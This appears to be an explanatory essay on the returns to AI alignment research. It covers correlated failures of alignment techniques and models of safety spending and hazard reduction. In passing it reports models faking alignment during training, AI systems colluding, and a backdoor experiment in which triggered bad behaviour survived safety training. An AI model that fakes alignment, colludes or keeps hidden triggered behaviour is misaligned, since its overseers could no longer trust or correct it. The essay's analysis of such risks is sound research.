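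Alignment looks most like a bundle of problems in research agendas. The Alignment Project, a programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides alignment research into areas. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes one area, which has four parts: how training shapes a model, how the model behaves in new situations, how people can supervise work they can't easily judge, and how to prevent failures in the worst case. Together, these parts contain more than 30 numbered subproblems.

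Some of these subproblems depend on one another. Proofs about one form of debate between AI systems guarantee honesty in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is 0.1%, the chance of no dishonest answer is 37% in 1,000 independent cases and about 0.005% in 10,000. That error rate may be acceptable for everyday questions but not where a single error could be disastrous, so UK AISI lists a separate subproblem about restricting what a system can do in the remaining cases. The proofs also assume that training has come close enough to an equilibrium, and detecting this is another subproblem on the list. Researchers can therefore divide alignment into parts, as the agenda does, but the parts' benefits don't necessarily add up.

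### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast defence in depth, in which only one of several layers has to work, with a "unitary model", in which researchers look for a single extremely dependable technique. They note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind invoked it in 2025 when discussing misuse. In the same year, the researcher Neel Nanda described interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, as one layer among several.

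Dung and Mai favour defence in depth because no single technique seems reliable enough. In their example, one technique has a 1% chance of failure, while ten others each have a 10% chance. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, that chance is 10%, which makes the ten worse than the single technique.

Most of the benefit disappears well before the correlation becomes perfect. Suppose that a shared condition with a 2% chance of occurring would make all ten techniques fail, and that their failures are otherwise independent. If each technique has a 10% chance of failing overall, the correlation between any two is only about 0.18. Yet the chance that all ten fail is 2%, 200 million times higher than under full independence. An eleventh technique with the same weakness would leave that chance at 2%. An unrelated technique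 that fails 30% of the time would reduce it to 0.6%.

To find out how much real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that might make them fail:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the extra cost of safety.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they are aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
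- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models apply what they learned in alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that might make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | 5 |
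| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system rates answers according to written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
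| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains them on the combined result | 2 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit current training methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. By these ratings, adding AI feedback to human feedback doesn't protect against any condition that defeats human feedback alone. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since the only weakness they share is dangerous generalisation. Scientist AI is the only technique without that weakness. But Scientist AI and iterated amplification are both expensive, so pressure to cut costs could remove both at once.

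These ratings are Dung and Mai's own judgments, and they call their analysis exploratory. The number of shared weaknesses isn't a correlation, because it leaves out how likely each condition is. Two techniques might share five unlikely weaknesses, or one that is almost certain to matter. At least one rating is also doubtful, because Dung and Mai count neither deception nor collusion against iterated amplification, although they say when discussing the technique that it may be prone to both.

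Dung and Mai cite some direct evidence of shared failure, an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) with language models that behaved badly whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Even in combination, human feedback, training on harmless answers and training against adversarial prompts could fail to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that several layers can miss the same problem, but it does not show how often this would happen with problems that arise on their own.

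When alignment techniques share a weakness, the first few can bring large gains, but once that weakness accounts for most of the remaining risk, adding similar techniques achieves almost nothing. Further progress then depends on fixing the weakness or finding a technique that avoids it. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour techniques that fail in different ways, even if those techniques are individually less reliable. But not every combination is practical. It is unclear whether Scientist AI would work with current training methods, and debate and iterated amplification depend on a model learning its abilities and its alignment in the same process.

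### Benefit curves in models of safety spending

Anyone who wants to calculate how much to spend on safety has to choose a curve. The simplest is a straight line. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligent AI created that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He also guessed that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point:

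risk after t years = 50% − t percentage points

At that rate, solving alignment would take about 50 years. McAleese used this estimate to judge whether delaying superintelligence would be worthwhile. A year's delay would reduce total risk if other dangers, which an aligned superintelligence might prevent, added less than one point of risk a year. He estimated that natural disasters such as asteroids add only about 0.0001 points a year, but human-made risks could be much larger.

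McAleese expected the easiest results to come first, which would slow progress. But he also expected more researchers to join and experiments to become more relevant as AI systems came to resemble the first superintelligence. He guessed that together these effects would make progress roughly linear over time. As with record life expectancy, though, linear progress over time means logarithmic returns if effort grows exponentially. If effort grows by 25% a year, one point of progress a year is about three points per doubling of total effort.

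McAleese also argued that the average rate of progress would be linear even if progress itself were not. This is true by definition for an average over any whole period, and a funder can't use it to predict what the next year of research would achieve. He called the estimates very uncertain.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, used a logistic curve instead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) Let S be how well prepared people are when AGI arrives:

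chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. Preparedness combines research with influence over AI developers, and users can set how well one substitutes for the other in the formula. The table shows how the chance of success changes with a funder's starting money when the baseline is $4 billion. Success is worth 2% less for each year it is delayed.

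| Starting money | Discounted chance of success | Average gain per extra $100 million since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 3.2% | |
| $40 million | 4.4% | 3.4 points |
| $400 million | 9.2% | 1.3 points |
| $4 billion | 31.7% | 0.6 points |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | 0.1 points |

Each tenfold increase in money adds more than the last, as on the lower part of a logistic curve. But the gain per dollar falls from one row to the next, because Cook and Corlouer also assume that spending has steeply diminishing returns. Doubling research spending in a given year makes the stock of research grow only 23% faster. So a curve can be S-shaped when plotted against preparedness but not when plotted against money.

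The logistic curve still affects when to spend. A funder with plenty of money should spend quickly to reach the steep part, while one with less may do better to save until it can afford to get there. Cook and Corlouer find that the best plan usually spends between 5% and 35% of capital a year, compared with actual spending of at most 3% at the time. The inputs are guesses, and Cook says he sometimes spent no more than five minutes on one. The model also assigns no value to outcomes between success and failure, although Cook and Corlouer suggest adding them as an extension.

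An economic model from 2025 has no S-shape at all. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that spending can remove part of the risk but never the rest:

remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, Nx is total spending and α is its effectiveness. In the baseline, the risk starts at 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part. The first year's GDP therefore reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points, the second by 0.125 and the third by 0.0625. Returns are nearly linear for small amounts. For example, the first tenth of a year's GDP removes 0.033 points and the second tenth removes 0.031.

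With these values, and counting only the lives of people alive today, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide assumed ranges, the best share averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in about two-thirds of cases. In a third of cases, the best choice is to spend nothing, which could never happen on a purely logarithmic curve starting from zero.

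Fudenberg and Koh come closest to a literal threshold. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, while a safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, advances at a constant speed. Catastrophe has a hazard, the rate at which it occurs given that it hasn't occurred yet. If D is how far the more advanced company has gone beyond the safety threshold, then

hazard = 0 when D is zero or less

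hazard = λ₀ + φ(D) when D is above zero

(Here φ is a function of distance, not Jones's removable share.) If φ(D) is always zero, the hazard jumps to λ₀ at the threshold and stays there. With λ₀ at 0.1 a year, spending five years above the threshold brings a 39% chance of catastrophe, whether just above it or far above it. If λ₀ is zero and φ(D) grows with distance, risk above the threshold is a matter of degree.

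Spending doesn't move this threshold, so the model can't show the returns to safety research directly, but it does show an indirect benefit of faster safety progress. Let α be how much a company's own progress raises its profits, β how much its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible development. When the hazard above the threshold is constant, a safe pace can be stable only if that hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). With α = 2 and β = 1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers this minimum from 0.5 to 0.1. Competitors can therefore hold back at lower levels of danger when safety progress is faster. Just above the minimum, racing is also stable, so Fudenberg and Koh don't predict that companies will choose the safe pace.

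In Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, safety research does reduce the hazard, and it does so in proportion. Safety knowledge, S, multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), so adding ln 2, or 0.693, to S halves all later hazard. Adding up the hazard over the whole period of danger gives the cumulative hazard, H:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly every mental task. A month of safety research at the usual level, 5% of a company's computing power, removes 8.3% of all later hazard. At that rate, halving the hazard takes about eight months. Adding computing power has diminishing returns. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, that research would have 20 times as much but learning would be only 2.7 times as fast, so each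 halving would still take 2.9 months.

The main policy in Gan moves computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, because knowledge gained then can protect for longer. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months. The policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, the policy lowers it to 14%. Cumulative hazard falls by about half in both cases, but the chance of catastrophe falls by 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second. Gan presents these numbers as consequences of the AI Futures Project's judgments, not as estimates.

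The steady halving depends on safety knowledge staying useful for stronger AI systems, which is not certain. Cook and Corlouer assume that research loses about 3% of its value each year. They guess that only 1% to 30% of the research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050.

A safety rule can also create a threshold when the underlying progress is gradual. In Gan's study of risk limits, the final AI system would have about 57 times the permitted monthly hazard if nobody did safety research. Meeting the limit requires halving the hazard about 5.8 times, which would take at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. Five halvings would greatly reduce the danger but still exceed the limit. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet the limit without delaying development by more than a year.

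Nobody has estimated any of these curves from data on alignment research. Gan says that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, and derives the 8.3% figure from the AI Futures Project's two risk judgments. To do this, Gan treats the effect of the whole system of risk caps, a fall from 75% to 40%, as the effect of a 12-month pause. We can use the models to work out what follows from a given curve, but not to determine which curve is right.

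### How steady progress can look like a threshold

Halving the cumulative hazard replaces the chance of survival with its square root. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, the chance of survival rises from 25% to 50%. Another halving raises survival to 71%, so the chance of catastrophe falls to 29%. For someone who starts with a 99% chance of catastrophe, the same two halvings raise the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, and then to 32%.

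| Halvings of cumulative hazard | Starting at 25% | Starting at 75% | Starting at 99% | Starting at 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% | 99% | 99.9999% |
| 1 | 13% | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 7% | 29% | 68% | 97% |
| 3 | 4% | 16% | 44% | 82% |
| 4 | 2% | 8% | 25% | 58% |
| 5 | 1% | 4% | 13% | 35% |

From 75%, the gains shrink with every halving, but from 99% they are 9 points, then 22, then 25, before they begin to shrink. The most a single halving can add is 25 points, when it starts from exactly 75%. (If s is the chance of survival after the halving, it was s² before, so the gain is s − s², which is largest when s is one half.) A first halving therefore looks most valuable from 75%, the AI Futures Project's estimate for full-speed development.

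People who see alignment as a threshold and people who see it as a matter of degree could disagree partly because they start at different points on the same curve. Published estimates vary widely. Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10% for an extreme outcome. For people who start from these figures, each halving of the hazard would reduce the risk by less than the one before. Someone who starts at 99% would see little improvement at first and then a rapid fall in risk, even though research was reducing the hazard at a constant rate.

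The last column starts from the same odds as the drone company in MIRI's dialogue. Four halvings of the hazard raise the chance of success to 42%, while eight fivefold improvements in the odds raise it only to 28%. So even from a pessimistic starting point, the distance to success depends on whether a given amount of work multiplies the odds or divides the hazard, and by how much.

Different estimates of the initial risk can't explain all of the disagreement. Repeated halving assumes that research can keep reducing the hazard gradually. If the hazard instead stayed at its full level until someone found a missing idea, there would be a real threshold, whatever the initial risk was.

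Returns to resources also depend on how much effort each halving of H takes. If every halving takes the same amount, the table's columns show the returns, which increase for the first three steps when the risk starts at 99%. If each halving requires total effort to double, H is inversely proportional to total effort. Starting at 99% after one unit of effort, the second unit lowers the risk by 9 points, the third and fourth by an average of 11 each, the next four by an average of 6, and the eight after that by an average of 2. Returns are then close to linear at first and diminish later, whereas they diminish immediately if the risk starts at 75%.

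All this assumes that people know the cumulative hazard, H, but they are very unsure of it. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy, with H = 0.05, or hard, with H = 5. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 52%. If H were known and gave the same 52% risk, halving H would reduce the risk to 31%. With H uncertain, halving it reduces the risk only to 47%, because an easy problem was already fairly safe and a hard one remains very dangerous.

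A wider range of possible values for H removes the S-shape almost entirely. Suppose H is equally likely to lie in any doubling within the range from 0.01 to 100. The chance of catastrophe is then 56%, and halving H three times reduces it to 49%, 41% and 34%, by about 7.5 points each time. If every halving requires total effort to double, returns are logarithmic, as they are for any single problem with a log-uniform prior. If every halving takes the same effort, returns are linear until the risk becomes small.
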